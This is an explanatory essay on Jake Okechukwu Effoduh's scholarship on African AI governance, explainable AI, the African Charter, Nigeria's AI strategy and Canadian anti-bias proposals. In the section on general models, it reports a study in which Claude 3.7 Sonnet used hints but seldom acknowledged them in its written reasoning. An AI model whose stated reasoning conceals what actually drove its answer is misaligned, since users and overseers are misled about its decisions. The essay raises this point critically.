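# Jake Okechukwu Effoduh on AI governance, human rights and African perspectives

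## Effoduh's work and the African policy setting

Jake Okechukwu Effoduh is a Nigerian human rights lawyer who teaches technology law at Toronto Metropolitan University in Canada. He writes about how African states should regulate artificial intelligence (AI), what human rights law requires when software is used in decisions about people, and how the Global South can help make international rules for AI. "Global South" here means the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America; Effoduh uses the term but grants that it may be outdated. His arguments draw on African human rights law and on a school of legal scholars who are suspicious of how international law came to be.

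### From human rights advocacy to AI

Effoduh came to law through radio. In his late teens he presented a weekly local programme for BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, on police brutality, job discrimination, forced disappearances and other problems facing ordinary Nigerians. He later told Osgoode Hall Law School in Toronto about some of the people he interviewed: "I felt like I should have been leading them to court." He earned law degrees in Nigeria, at Oxford and at Osgoode. His Toronto Metropolitan University faculty profile, *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh*, lists advocacy before the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, the East African Court, the Inter-American Commission, the UN Human Rights Council and the court of the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). Individuals can bring human rights complaints against member governments to the ECOWAS Court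 without first going through their national courts.

He has also studied that court as a scholar. Toronto Metropolitan University's list of his publications includes two articles from 2022 on the subject. One title describes the ECOWAS Court's impact on Nigeria's executive as "modest", and the other describes its relation with Nigerian activists as a "robust symbiosis". On this view, a regional court can be useful to campaigners even where a government largely ignores it. This background is relevant to his later proposals for international AI rules, because he knew from close up how weakly such rules can bind.

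Effoduh turned to AI in 2016, when he spoke on a panel about regulating it at a World Economic Forum meeting in China. According to Open AIR's *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh*, he wrote his doctorate at Osgoode on the "legitimization" of AI for human rights in English-speaking Africa. He wanted to know how governments come to treat AI systems as acceptable, and on what terms. After a two-year delay during the COVID-19 pandemic, he interviewed politicians, judges, software developers, activists and policy officials in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. He concluded that importing foreign systems was making the three states dependent on outsiders. It is unclear when he received the degree, since one Toronto Metropolitan University entry calls him "Dr" but lists his education as "PhD Candidate".

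Effoduh has been a tenure-track assistant professor at Toronto Metropolitan University's Lincoln Alexander School of Law since 1 January 2024, according to his own post, which TheCable reproduced in *Nigeria's Jake Effoduh appointed assistant professor at Canadian law school*. He was previously Chief Counsel of the Africa-Canada AI and Data Innovation Consortium, which applied AI and large data sets to questions of governance. While at Osgoode, York University's law school, he also helped the university win a $7.25 million grant for using AI to manage disease outbreaks and health policy.

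He still holds that post, and teaches technology law, data science law and cybersecurity law. The World Economic Forum's profile of him, which is recent enough to include his article on refereeing at the 2026 football World Cup, also lists him as a Rogers Cybersecure Catalyst Fellow, editor-in-chief of the *Transnational Tech Law Review*, a UNESCO expert on AI and the rule of law, and a member of the Forum's council on frontier risks. The university dates the Rogers fellowship to 2025/26, so it may have ended. In May 2026 he was also listed as a fellow at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, but neither the Forum's profile nor the university's mentions this. As part of his current research, he holds a grant to evaluate regulatory remedies for algorithmic bias against Black Canadians.

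### His part in Nigeria's AI policy

The size of Effoduh's role in Nigeria's AI policy varies by document. He joined the debate early, before the government had an AI policy. In November 2021 the digital rights group Paradigm Initiative published his policy brief, *Towards A Rights-Respecting Artificial Intelligence Policy for Nigeria* (Effoduh, 2021), which presented the country as an AI "champion" in Africa because of its new national AI centre.

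Drafting began the next year. On 11 August 2022, the National Information Technology Development Agency (NITDA), the federal body for IT policy, invited experts to apply to help. Its head later said in a speech, published by ITEdgeNews as *AI requires policies to guide its development and deployment in Nigeria*, that it had chosen 63 volunteers from 351 applicants. ITPulse's *National Policy on Artificial Intelligence ready for transmission to Federal Executive Council* (2023) reports that the volunteers and NITDA's staff had a first draft by March 2023. In August 2023, according to JD Supra, the communications ministry announced that it would expand the draft into a national strategy, and the government published it in September 2025.

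Osgoode's undated profile credits Effoduh with "leading the drafting process" for Nigeria's "comprehensive AI policy". He was still a student when Osgoode wrote this, so it must refer to the earlier draft. NITDA's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025) lists him as number 116 of 151 contributors, with his Toronto law school as his affiliation and no special role. Its closing credits name the minister, Bosun Tijani, for "conceptualisation" and Olubunmi Ajala, who heads the national AI centre, for "modelling". The list confirms that he contributed to the strategy, but the claim that he led the drafting of the earlier policy rests on the profile from Osgoode, his former law school. The claim may well be true, but the speech and the news report both credit a group of 63.

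The list also gives Huawei, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon or Google as the contributor's employer in 22 of its 151 entries, and seven of these name Huawei. Being consulted doesn't mean that these contributors drafted the text, and a government has to ask cloud providers to find out what they can deliver. Still, the five-page list could be a starting point for anyone studying who writes Africa's AI rules.

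### Third World Approaches to International Law

The Carnegie Endowment's *Jake Okechukwu Effoduh* introduces Effoduh as a "TWAIL scholar". TWAIL, or Third World Approaches to International Law, is a school of legal scholarship. Its members hold that international law grew out of colonial rule and still favours powerful states, and they want to change it.

At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, the European powers agreed on rules for claiming African territory, and no African ruler had a seat. International lawyers of the period reserved full sovereignty for "civilised" states, and European governments decided which states those were. African countries gained formal equality at independence, mostly around 1960, but others had already settled the international rules on borders, debts and foreign property. TWAIL scholars argue that this pattern outlived the empires, and that a rule can treat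 all states alike on paper yet favour those that drafted it or can afford the lawyers and laboratories it requires. Coloniality is the broader term for the persistence of colonial patterns of power and knowledge after formal colonial rule has ended.

Even so, most TWAIL scholars do not advise African governments to avoid international law altogether. They point out that poorer states have also used the system for their own ends. In 1962, for example, newly independent countries helped pass a UN General Assembly resolution on every people's sovereignty over its natural resources. In these scholars' view, weaker parties can make use of treaties, courts and human rights, and the task is to rewrite the rules and include more people in writing them.

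Both sides appear in the titles of Effoduh's recent work. One 2025 article is about whether Third World countries will be "left behind" in AI governance, and a February 2026 chapter is called "Towards a Universal Convention on Artificial Intelligence for Humanity". The two are in tension. If powerful states have bent every earlier treaty to their advantage, a TWAIL scholar who proposes a treaty on AI should explain why it would turn out differently, who would draft it, and how weaker states would hold stronger ones to it.

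Another difficulty is that the school argues on behalf of states, and sovereignty protects a government from its own citizens' complaints as well as protecting the country from outside domination. The ECOWAS Court and the African Commission, where Effoduh did part of his advocacy, hear cases against African governments. A human rights lawyer with that background can hardly treat "let Africans decide" as a sufficient answer, because it doesn't specify which Africans should decide.

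### The African Charter and Resolution 473

The main legal text for that purpose is the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, a treaty that African states adopted in 1981 and that came into force in 1986. It binds the states that have joined. Like other human rights treaties, it protects individuals' dignity, liberty and right to a hearing. It is distinctive in also imposing duties on individuals and giving rights to *peoples*, including the right to development and the right to dispose freely of their wealth and natural resources. A lawyer can therefore use it to argue about a community's loss as well as a single person's. However, no article protects privacy, which is a gap that matters for AI.

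The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights (ACHPR) has eleven members and is based in Banjul, The Gambia. It interprets the Charter, hears complaints and reviews the reports that states must file, but it cannot force governments to comply. At its session of April and May 2026, the Commission counted seven of 54 states up to date with their reports, eighteen with more than three overdue and six that had never filed one.

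In February 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT's release, the Commission (ACHPR) addressed AI in its *Resolution on the need to undertake a Study* (2021), usually cited as Resolution 473. The resolution is soft law, meant to guide conduct without being legally binding. The Commission called on states to make sure that AI is compatible with the Charter and to work towards a comprehensive legal and ethical framework for it. It asked the African Union (AU), the organisation of the continent's 55 states, to develop a regional framework. It also called for systems with far-reaching consequences for people to stay under "meaningful human control", and wanted this principle codified as a human rights norm.

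Two of the resolution's requests come close to Effoduh's themes. The Commission urged states to ensure that AI from other continents is adjusted to African needs, and to take African values seriously when they write rules, so as to address what it called "global epistemic injustice". Among those values it named Ubuntu, a family of African ethical ideas on which a person is constituted by relations with others. It also urged states to make sure that decisions involving AI are "easily understandable to those affected", but did not ask that those people be able to challenge the decisions. Someone might therefore understand why a machine refused her a benefit and still have nowhere to complain. The resolution also lists privacy among the rights "under the African Charter", which requires a generous reading because the Charter has no article on privacy.

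Finally, the Commission committed to a study, with help from African experts, that it could use to develop guidelines. Progress has been slow. Future Media News' *African Commission on Human and People's Rights (ACHPR) Focal Point* (2024) announced a consultation on a draft, to be held in Kigali on 30 September and 1 October 2024 under Commissioner Solomon Ayele Dersso. A full text, ACHPR's *Study on human and peoples' rights and artificial intelligence* (2025), followed in April 2025. Biometric Update's *Comments wanted on study detailing rights impact of AI adoption in Africa* reported that the Commission had invited the public to comment on it.

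The AI study had been written, but the Commission had not adopted it by late May 2026, according to its session communiqués, more than five years after the resolution. The study is not among the adopted documents listed in ACHPR's *Final communiqué of the 84th Ordinary Session* (2025), which covers July of that year, or in the communiqués of the 85th session (October 2025), the 86th (February and March 2026) and the 87th (April and May 2026). The Commission does adopt studies of this kind, including one on climate change and human rights at the 87th session.

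### Strategies, bills and laws

The AU has two further instruments that bear on AI, but only one is a treaty. It is the AU Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection, often called the Malabo Convention after the capital of Equatorial Guinea, where leaders adopted it in 2014. The convention needed fifteen ratifications and came into force only in June 2023. It binds only the states that have ratified it, which must protect personal data by law and set up an authority to enforce that protection.

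The African Union's Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers, endorsed the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. The strategy sets out what member states should do between 2025 and 2030 to benefit from AI, build skills and infrastructure, limit the risks, attract investment and cooperate with one another. It is not legally binding. Effoduh has both praised it and harshly criticized it.

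Nigeria illustrates this difference between a strategy and a law, which recurs throughout the debate. OECD.AI's *National Artificial Intelligence Strategy (NAIS)* (2026) summarises the national strategy as a five-year vision of Nigeria as a global leader in ethical and inclusive AI. If a bank's software turned down a trader in Lagos for a loan, she could not sue under that strategy. She could rely on the Nigeria Data Protection Act of 2023, an ordinary data protection statute that gives her more than any text with "artificial intelligence" in its title. Nigeria Computer Society's *Ethics Regulation and Responsible AI in Nigeria* (2026) summarises section 37 of the Act as giving people the right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone and that has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a written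 law or explicitly consented to by the person. Even then, she must be able to have a human step in, put her side and contest the result.

Bills bind nobody until a parliament passes them, and administrative rules may bind only the state itself. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, finds several AI proposals before Nigeria's National Assembly but no AI-specific statute. It also records that since February 2025 federal bodies have needed NITDA's approval to buy AI-enabled systems worth 10 million naira or more. This procurement rule is quite possibly the most effective AI regulation in the country, because it applies before a system is put into use.

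The same order holds across the continent. Data protection laws are the most common, with more than 35 of the AU's 55 members having one. More than a dozen members have published a national AI strategy or policy. AI bills are rarer, though Adaramola, in *Nigeria moves toward comprehensive AI regulation*, names Angola, Egypt, Kenya and Morocco among the states that have moved towards governing AI since the European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. These figures are minimums, and exact ones are less reliable than they look because they depend heavily on what is counted. Nigeria could have been counted as having an AI policy in 2023, based on its draft, or in 2025, when it published its strategy, but it would still not count as having an AI law.

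Under a data protection act, a trader in Lagos thus has some rights against an automated decision, while the texts written specifically for AI mostly give her none. Effoduh's writing starts from this situation and addresses three questions. What does a government or company owe a person when a machine makes a decision about her? Who should write Africa's rules for such machines, and whose legal traditions should they draw on? How should international law respond when the firms that build these systems are mostly beyond the reach of the states where people live with the results?

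## Explanations people can use and decisions they can contest

Most international guidelines on AI ask for systems to be explainable, so that the people affected can get an explanation of an output in terms they understand. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, links explanation to the ability to dispute an outcome, and says people should know when they are dealing with an AI system. In *A Global South Perspective on Explainable AI*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Effoduh (2024) accepts that aim but objects to the audience that developers and regulators have in mind.

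### Who an explanation is for

A program that reads X-rays might highlight the part of the image that led to its diagnosis. A doctor can use this to judge whether the diagnosis is reasonable, but only because she knows what a healthy lung looks like. It explains very little to a patient without that training. Whether an explanation is understandable therefore depends on a person's knowledge and language, and on the institutions she deals with. Effoduh argues that the dominant standards assume Western knowledge, languages and institutions, and that engineering alone cannot correct this. Local people have to do some of the explaining, in forms their communities already use.

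Effoduh's simplest example is credit scoring. Many Kenyans save and borrow through a *chama*, an informal group whose members pay in regularly and draw on the pooled money. None of the credit-scoring tools Effoduh came across in sub-Saharan Africa could account for a person's reliability in paying into a chama. If such a tool rejects a woman who has paid into one for ten years and gives "insufficient credit history" as the reason, that may describe the model accurately, but it won't show her that the model leaves out the best evidence in her favour. Effoduh wants developers to state at the outset which financial culture a system comes from.

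He is less sure whether the world needs a common standard for explainable AI. Without one, regulators have trouble checking whether a system complies, but a universal standard might displace local approaches. He leaves the question open. That is a gap for a lawyer, because a company could defend almost any explanation as suited to its context unless regulators had a minimum standard to enforce.

### Lean cattle and ultrasound scans

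The article draws on Effoduh's doctoral fieldwork. Between December 2020 and November 2023 he spent twenty non-consecutive months in the region and interviewed 255 people, mostly in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa. Some were AI experts, and others used AI at work, including gold miners whose software combined sensor and equipment data to warn of unstable rock. Hardly any of the users he describes had received an explanation of how their system reached its results. Currency dealers in Abuja, who used an app to forecast black-market exchange rates, wanted the names of the people who had built it so that they could reassure customers. The app had pictures for more than 40 currencies but listed Nigeria's currency as "other".

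Interviews like these are good evidence that a problem exists and weaker evidence of how common it is. Effoduh mostly describes people who were still using the tools, and a farmer who had tried an app and deleted it might give a different account.

In Kenya, farmers photographed their cows and uploaded the pictures to a mobile platform, with help from local technical operators. Image-recognition software looked for signs of disease and suggested treatment. Herders with Boran and Sahiwal cattle told Effoduh that the software regularly labelled their animals undernourished. Both breeds are small and lean, walk long distances to graze and need relatively little feed. (He calls them indigenous, although the Sahiwal came to Kenya from South Asia in the twentieth century.) The platform displayed an "optimal" weight template that resembled Holstein, Angus or Hereford cattle, larger breeds that Western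 farmers have selected for milk or beef, so a healthy Boran looked starved by comparison.

The herders suspected this but couldn't confirm it. The operators couldn't explain the outputs either, and the platform gave users no way to ask about the template or report an animal's breed. Some herders therefore found it hard to justify spending money on the supplements the software recommended, even though the advice may sometimes have been sound. Effoduh reports no veterinary examination of the cattle and no count of the errors, so his explanation that the data were unrepresentative is plausible but untested. He presents it as tentative, writing that the data "may be partly responsible".

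The herder needed to know which breed the software was comparing his cow with. An image highlighting the cow's ribs would have accurately shown what the software relied on but would not have helped him, since he could already see them. The developers knew the comparison breed, and the herder's knowledge of Boran cattle would have shown them their mistake. This case is the article's best support for Effoduh's claim that explanation needs contact between users and developers.

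He found that contact in Tanzania, at a women's health organisation that was trying out an AI ultrasound tool. The tool was for women who could not afford a specialist centre or would have had to travel or wait a long time for one. A health worker swept a wand-like probe across the woman's abdomen several times, and it sent what it captured to a tablet by Bluetooth. The software then picked out features of the images and showed its findings about the pregnancy in simple graphics. Many women were thrilled to see a simulation of the baby. But the software sometimes flagged a possible concern without explaining why, or gave a different assessment from the previous scan, and some women became worried or stopped trusting it.

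The organisation's staff, mainly midwives and public health specialists, asked the mostly foreign development team for training and learned how the system handled data, how its interface worked and how well it performed. Staff and volunteers then sat with the women and explained the measurements in Swahili, using familiar anecdotes. They pointed out possible errors, told women when they needed a follow-up examination and answered pregnancy questions unrelated to the tablet. Effoduh calls them human "AI explainers" and compares them to midwives and to griots, the musicians and storytellers who have long preserved and interpreted history for communities in Mali and Senegal.

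### Trust in a wrong answer

The comparison combines two quite different roles: a griot makes information meaningful to an audience, while a midwife also knows enough about pregnancy to notice when a measurement looks wrong. Effoduh hopes that explainers will act as a check on biased outputs. The midwives in Tanzania perhaps could, because they had medical knowledge that did not come from the software. A gifted storyteller with a week's training on the same tablet would lack the knowledge to do so.

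The explainers also probably could not give the software's actual reasons. Effoduh writes that they described the "rationale behind specific measurements", but a course on interfaces and performance figures would teach them how often the system erred, not why it flagged a particular scan. They probably gave a midwife's own account of what such a measurement can mean. That may well be more useful to a pregnant woman, but she should know that it is a second opinion and not the software's reasoning.

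Effoduh reports that the explainers improved the women's understanding and trust. He had no comparison group and did not measure whether the women made better decisions, which matters because people can come to trust bad outputs as well as good ones. If, for example, the software is right about 90 scans in 100 and women follow its advice 70% of the time, whether or not it is right, they act on 63 correct readings and 7 wrong ones. If an explainer merely makes the tool more credible, so that they follow it 90% of the time, they act on 81 correct readings and 9 wrong ones. That does good overall if a missed warning is about as harmful as a false one, but not if the two extra errors are dangerous. An explainer who can recognise some of the ten misread scans would help far more. Researchers could find out which kind of explainer a programme has by placing explainers in some clinics and not in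 others, and comparing the women's decisions with a sonographer's readings.

*Black Futures by Design* (Effoduh, 2026), Effoduh's later report on a conference he convened in Toronto, includes a warning that people fail to question AI because it has "a god-like existence". (The report credits the remark to two different speakers.) A respected person who speaks for the machine in the local language could strengthen that effect, even with the best intentions.

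An explanation also doesn't repair the data. The cattle software would still misjudge Boran cows even if someone explained its template to every herder in Kenya. Effoduh concedes that his examples reflect problems broader than explainability, which would help users and developers notice such problems but not fundamentally fix them. Noticing them is still useful, because a herder who knows about the template can ignore the diagnosis, even though he can't get a correct one from the software.

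### Specialised tools in an age of general models

Some developers had objected that explainability was too demanding a requirement because its meaning varies by field. Effoduh replied that they could build specialised systems for settings they understand well instead of general-purpose ones. He thought this would also lower the risk of cultural insensitivity. The industry has since moved towards general-purpose models, which now do much of the work that once needed separate programs.

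His own examples don't fit this advice well, because the cattle software, the currency app and the ultrasound tool were all specialised. The cattle software performed badly because its reference data lacked Boran cattle, and a narrower purpose would not have fixed that.

Effoduh also proposes that users should be able to generate explanations in their own language, including their dialect and familiar expressions. General-purpose language models are best placed to do this. A herder can now show one a photograph of his cow, ask in Swahili whether she is too thin, and then ask about the breed. When Effoduh wrote the article, researchers at the University of Cape Town were working on something broadly similar, with visuals, dashboards and stories for people with different levels of literacy.

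How good a general model's answer would be depends partly on the language. *AfroBench* (2025), a set of tests by Jessica Ojo and colleagues covering 64 African languages, showed that models performed much better in English than in African languages on most tasks. The gap was smaller for languages with more text available for training, so Swahili speakers can expect better answers than speakers of most other African languages.

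A fluent explanation may also misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints to test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only about a quarter of the time. Developers have since replaced the models in both sets of tests, so the figures are a poor guide to current performance. But somebody still has to check a model's account of its own reasoning. For the herder, a wrong explanation from a chatbot could be worse than getting none from the old app, because it would sound plausible.

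Effoduh's advice is more convincing when applied to particular uses of a model than to the model as a whole. A vet can photograph two hundred healthy Boran cows and count how many the software classifies as underfed, whether it runs on a small image classifier or a large general model. Nobody can run an equivalent check on a system that might have to answer any question. A government could therefore buy a general model but approve it for one task at a time, after testing it on local cases of each task.

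### From understanding to challenge

Even a herder who learned about the template, and so knew that the diagnosis was wrong, would have had nobody to tell. To contest a decision, a person has to know that a machine was involved, learn enough of the reasons to dispute them, and have access to someone with the authority to change the result. Effoduh mentions this only briefly in the Carnegie article, when he calls for a framework that would let people challenge or change an outcome. He has since put it more strongly, describing a system that people cannot challenge as impunity rather than innovation.

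Nigeria's data protection act and the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation already grant a right of this kind for certain fully automated decisions, though the African Commission's Resolution 473 did not ask for one. The Global Campus of Human Rights, a network of universities, connects the European right to the older right to an effective remedy, but notes that opaque systems make it harder to use.

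*Beyond the Consumer*, a 2025 policy brief by Effoduh, Friday and Idakwo with the campaign group Accountability Lab Nigeria, calls for companies to assess a technology's effects on human rights before deploying it in an African market. Under its proposals, governments would have to publish their agreements with technology firms, including the terms for sharing data, and independent bodies would oversee them. One of its examples is Rwanda's 25-year contract with Irembo, the private company that runs the country's online public services. The terms of such a contract may determine who has to answer a citizen's complaint about a service.

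In the brief, Effoduh and colleagues acknowledge that many courts lack technical expertise, money and independence. They cite Kenya's Huduma Namba digital identity scheme as a success, saying that the High Court ruled in 2020 that the rollout violated privacy rights. But in January 2020 the court let the scheme go ahead on condition that the government first put proper rules in place. A judge stopped the rollout of the cards in October 2021 because the government had not carried out a data protection impact assessment. This history helps their case, because the duty to assess a system beforehand gave the challengers something definite to enforce without having to prove how the technology had harmed any one person. However, Effoduh and colleagues do not propose penalties for a company that skips its assessment, or a procedure for individuals to complain.

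### Accurate detection under unrepaired rules

In *What a chip in a football teaches us about governing AI*, Effoduh uses the 2026 World Cup to argue that AI can perfect detection without repairing the rules and power structures around it. On this view, people still need explanations and ways to contest decisions even when a system makes fewer mistakes.

Alexander, in *There's No Justice in the World Cup when Technology Blows the Whistle*, describes how officials disallowed Croatia's equaliser against Portugal after a sensor in the ball registered a faint touch by a Croatian player's head, which made the goal offside. Opinio Juris' *Algorithmic Refereeing at the 2026 World Cup* (2026) grants that the semi-automated offside system is more accurate than any human eye. But football's laws give the referee "full authority", and it is legally unclear whose authority he exercises when he announces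 a result he could not have seen or checked.

A sensor can detect whether a player's head touched the ball, but football's governing bodies decide whether such a faint touch should cancel a goal and who may ask for a review. Accurate measurement is not enough for the cattle software either, because it might weigh every cow to the gram and still compare it with a Holstein, which may be the wrong standard.

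The football analogy has limits. It makes sense for a referee's decisions on the facts to be final, since a match can't wait for an appeal and the teams accepted that rule when they entered the competition. A person whom software has flagged as a fraud or an impostor never agreed to such a rule, and an error may affect her for years. If anything, this makes the case for a right to contest decisions stronger outside sport.

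### Putting the right to work in Canada

Effoduh has developed the idea into detailed legal proposals in Canada. He reports that conference participants raised the cases of Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, two Somali women. Officials moved to take away their refugee status after matching their faces to those of two other people, who had entered the country as Kenyan citizens. The government would not disclose how it had compared the photographs, and the Federal Court set aside the decision against the women in 2022. They won partly because they could challenge this secrecy, which someone without a lawyer might never have managed to do.

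The evidence on how often such matches fail is weaker than the report implies. One participant cited a 34% error rate for facial recognition in identifying Black women, against 0.8% for white men. Those figures closely resemble Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 results on how well commercial software identified a person's sex from a photograph. Matching one face to another is a different task, and the software they tested is now old.

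In September 2025 Canada's federal government set up an AI Strategy Task Force as part of a 30-day "national sprint", according to the government's *AI Strategy Task Force* page. None of its 27 initial members was Black, according to National Magazine's *'A clear act of tokenism'*. Three weeks later 60 people signed an open letter asking the prime minister and the AI minister to include Black Canadians with relevant expertise. Verdicts and Voices, a Canadian Bar Association podcast, lists Effoduh among the signatories in *Artificial intelligence, genuine bias* and quotes the letter's warning that Canada's Black community "bears some of the greatest harms from AI bias".

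The government added a 28th member, a Black law student, the same day. Gideon Christian, a law professor at Calgary who had also signed the letter, called this tokenism. In *Why I boycotted Ottawa's AI task force*, Christian (2025) explained that he made no submission to the consultation because he did not want to lend it legitimacy. A member of parliament replied in Policy Options (2025) that young people deserve to be included too. That is true, but the signatories had asked for expertise. National Magazine quotes Effoduh as saying that the issue was not "symbolic inclusion" but what Black scholars could add.

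A seat on a task force is a chance to contest a system before anyone builds it. Effoduh holds that developers should involve the people affected at that stage, as he told Silverberg, in *How TMU's Jake Effoduh prepares law students for AI's real impacts*. His conference, which brought together 70 experts in July 2025, was meant to do the same for policy. The Effoduh report of February 2026 makes five recommendations:

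- **Assessment and appeal.** Independent reviewers would evaluate the racial impact of the federal government's higher-impact automated systems before use, and departments would publish the results. A disparity above a binding threshold would suspend a system automatically until the department had fixed it. Individuals could appeal through the Canadian Human Rights Commission.
- **A standing council.** A Black AI Governance and Innovation Council would review proposed AI laws, and the minister would have to answer its public recommendations in writing.
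- **Investment.** A dedicated fund would give Black-led companies and researchers computing power and grants.
- **Bans and lawsuits.** Parliament would prohibit uses such as real-time facial recognition in public spaces and algorithmic risk scoring in immigration and child welfare decisions. People harmed could sue without having to prove that the algorithm caused the harm in their particular case.
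- **Afrofuturism.** Policy would draw on this tradition of imagining technology through Black history and culture, so that Black communities help to decide what AI is for.

The proposed right to sue goes well beyond the Carnegie article, in which people needed an explanation to challenge a decision. With this right, a claimant could succeed without learning how the model worked, which seems wise given how unreliable explanations can be. But an organisation might have to pay for a disparity that its software did not produce. This would hurt small firms most, and some participants worried that heavy compliance costs would shut out Black-owned businesses and asked for lighter duties on smaller companies.

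The suspension rule is the most forceful part of the plan but also the least finished. Effoduh does not propose a numerical threshold. If a system approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the second rate is three-quarters of the first. That would fail the four-fifths rule of thumb that American regulators use in employment cases, but it would pass a threshold of 70%. Effoduh also does not say whether to compare approvals or mistakes, and a system can look fair on one measure and unfair on the other. The assessments would also need data on race. In the session on health, participants disagreed about whether anyone should collect such data. Some thought that leaving race out hides discrimination, while others feared misuse and stigma. The recommendation in effect follows the first view, but it does not address the concerns about misuse and stigma.

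The federal directive that Effoduh wants to amend covers government departments, so the appeal route would not help someone refused a loan by a bank's software. The Human Rights Commission screens complaints and can refer them to a tribunal, but it does not overturn departments' decisions itself. It would need new powers to offer an appeal in the ordinary sense, and the report proposes only wider powers to investigate.

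The Canadian government published its national AI strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. The strategy acknowledged public scepticism but concluded that "Canadians need to trust in its promise". *Think Twice*, from the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, quotes that line in arguing that the government has given the public's concerns little consideration.

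## Who should write Africa's AI rules

Effoduh has become more critical of foreign rules. In 2024, he and two colleagues recommended several European ideas in their advice to African governments on data policy. In 2025 and 2026, he argued that African states adopt outside rules with too little adaptation, and that this keeps them subordinate to the countries and companies that dominate AI.

### Five proposals for governing data

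AI policies usually build on a country's rules for collecting, storing and sharing data. In *Toward a trustworthy and inclusive data governance policy*, Effoduh, Akpudo and Kong (2024) make five proposals for such rules in Africa. They say each state should begin by assessing its priorities, strengths and weaknesses. The assessment would cover where AI could do the most good, whether the country has the networks and computers to run it, which laws already protect personal data, and whether any regulator is in charge.

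The second proposal is a "human-centric" approach, in which organisations handle personal data securely, fairly and lawfully, and people know what happens to it. The article also calls for an independent data ombudsman, because the government is usually a country's largest data processor, and a ministry that runs a digital identity scheme, for example, shouldn't also judge complaints about it.

Third, national data policy should follow regional human rights standards, chiefly the African Charter and the Malabo Convention. Effoduh and colleagues admit that neither treaty has provisions directly on AI. They also count privacy among the Charter's values, a generous reading that the African Commission shared in Resolution 473. Following these standards would still be useful, because a government would have to justify its AI systems under commitments it had already made.

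Fourth, states should be cautious about AI in policing, criminal justice, immigration and national security. A software prediction alone should not give the police reasonable suspicion. Effoduh and colleagues borrow from the EU AI Act, which sorts systems by risk, bans some and imposes strict duties on others. The Act allows most AI for policing, education and hiring, subject to those duties. They suggest that African states might instead class powerful systems in law enforcement, education and employment as "unacceptable" until the states have enough local data for the systems to work properly.

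Finally, governments should insist on representative data, favour local systems and, where no local option exists, buy foreign ones through an open process. They should describe the problem they want to solve and let bidders propose solutions. A ministry might ask for a way to diagnose disease in Boran cattle instead of ordering an image-recognition platform. Open licences and training for local staff would make it easier to change supplier later.

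The article also suggests *data trusts*. In a data trust, people authorise an independent trustee, who must act in their interest, to decide who may use their data and on what terms. Kenyan herders could put photographs of their cattle into one. A company that wanted the pictures would have to negotiate with the trustee, who could charge a fee or insist that the company test its software on local breeds. A single herder lacks the bargaining power to do this. The trust would also have little bargaining power if the company could get similar pictures elsewhere, and somebody would have to pay and supervise the trustee.

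Data trusts are themselves an import, since trusts come from English law and one of the article's sources for the idea is a 2017 report on Britain's AI industry. Nigeria and Kenya inherited trust law from Britain, but Morocco did not. Its nearest equivalent to a trust may be the Islamic endowment, known there as *habous*.

### The argument from coloniality

Effoduh and Mudeyi (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, make a more political argument. They liken companies' use of African data to the colonial extraction of raw materials, and the spread of foreign AI rules to the legal codes that empires imposed. In the abstract of *Decolonizing the governance of artificial intelligence in Africa* (Effoduh, 2026), Effoduh applies this thinking to the Continental AI Strategy and to Morocco and Nigeria. Put together, the argument runs roughly as follows:

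1. A few powerful states and large companies make most of the rules for AI and own most of its infrastructure.
2. African states adopt those rules with little adaptation to their own law, institutions and needs.
3. This keeps them dependent on outsiders, both for technology and for ideas about how to govern it.
4. African states therefore need data sovereignty and epistemic sovereignty.

Effoduh calls the practice in step 2 regulatory mimicry. Others have made the same complaint. The 2024 article quotes Vincent Obia's phrase "regulatory annexation", and *AI Ethics Shopping and Governance and Shrinking in Africa* also refers to mimicry. Similar rules alone don't prove mimicry, since two countries can reach the same rule for good reasons of their own.

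Data sovereignty is the claim that a state or people should control data generated on its territory and share in the value of that data. Epistemic sovereignty is a society's power to govern by its own knowledge, legal traditions and values. A country could control its data without having epistemic sovereignty, for instance by storing all of it at home under a law copied from the European Union.

### Evidence of copying

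The claim about infrastructure is sound. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) cites an estimate that Africa accounts for less than 0.5% of the world's production of machine learning and large language models. The OECD's *AI governance in Africa* lists limited computing power among the region's most consistent constraints.

The claim about rules is true of the most powerful ones but too sweeping. Effoduh and Mudeyi say that the OECD's AI principles and the EU AI Act came from "boardrooms in Brussels, Washington, and Beijing", although China belongs to neither organisation. They also don't mention UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Six of its 24 expert drafters came from Africa, according to Yilma (2025) in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, and one of them has said that a clause on interconnected societies was meant to bring in Ubuntu. But UNESCO's text is only a recommendation,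 whereas the EU can fine companies under its Act, on which no African government had a vote.

The abstract of Effoduh's 2026 article names Morocco and Nigeria as cases of mimicry without setting out the evidence, but other accounts allow a partial check. Morocco has proposed legislation that would create an AI regulator. In *AI governance in North Africa*, Ogoh, Eke and Stahl (2026) studied policy documents from the region, including Morocco's. Yilma and Wodajo (2025), in *Strategy as Governance*, summarise their findings as showing that governance there is moving closer to European and North American models. Morocco also depends on a European company for technology. Techsoma reports that it has a partnership with the French firm Mistral AI to develop models in Arabic, Amazigh and other African languages. This dependence is useful because it could give Amazigh speakers models in their own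 language, which few other companies have offered them.

Effoduh's charge of mimicry is harder to support for Nigeria. The country has no AI law, so any mimicry must be in its strategy or its general laws. Its rule that federal bodies need approval for larger AI purchases does not follow the pattern of the EU Act. Iluobe and Selvan rated thirteen national strategies on their attention to safety, and only Nigeria's and Morocco's scored "high". Nigeria's score doesn't refute Effoduh, because a chapter on risk copied from Europe would score well too. To prove mimicry, he would need to compare the texts clause by clause and show that the drafters had passed over a suitable local alternative.

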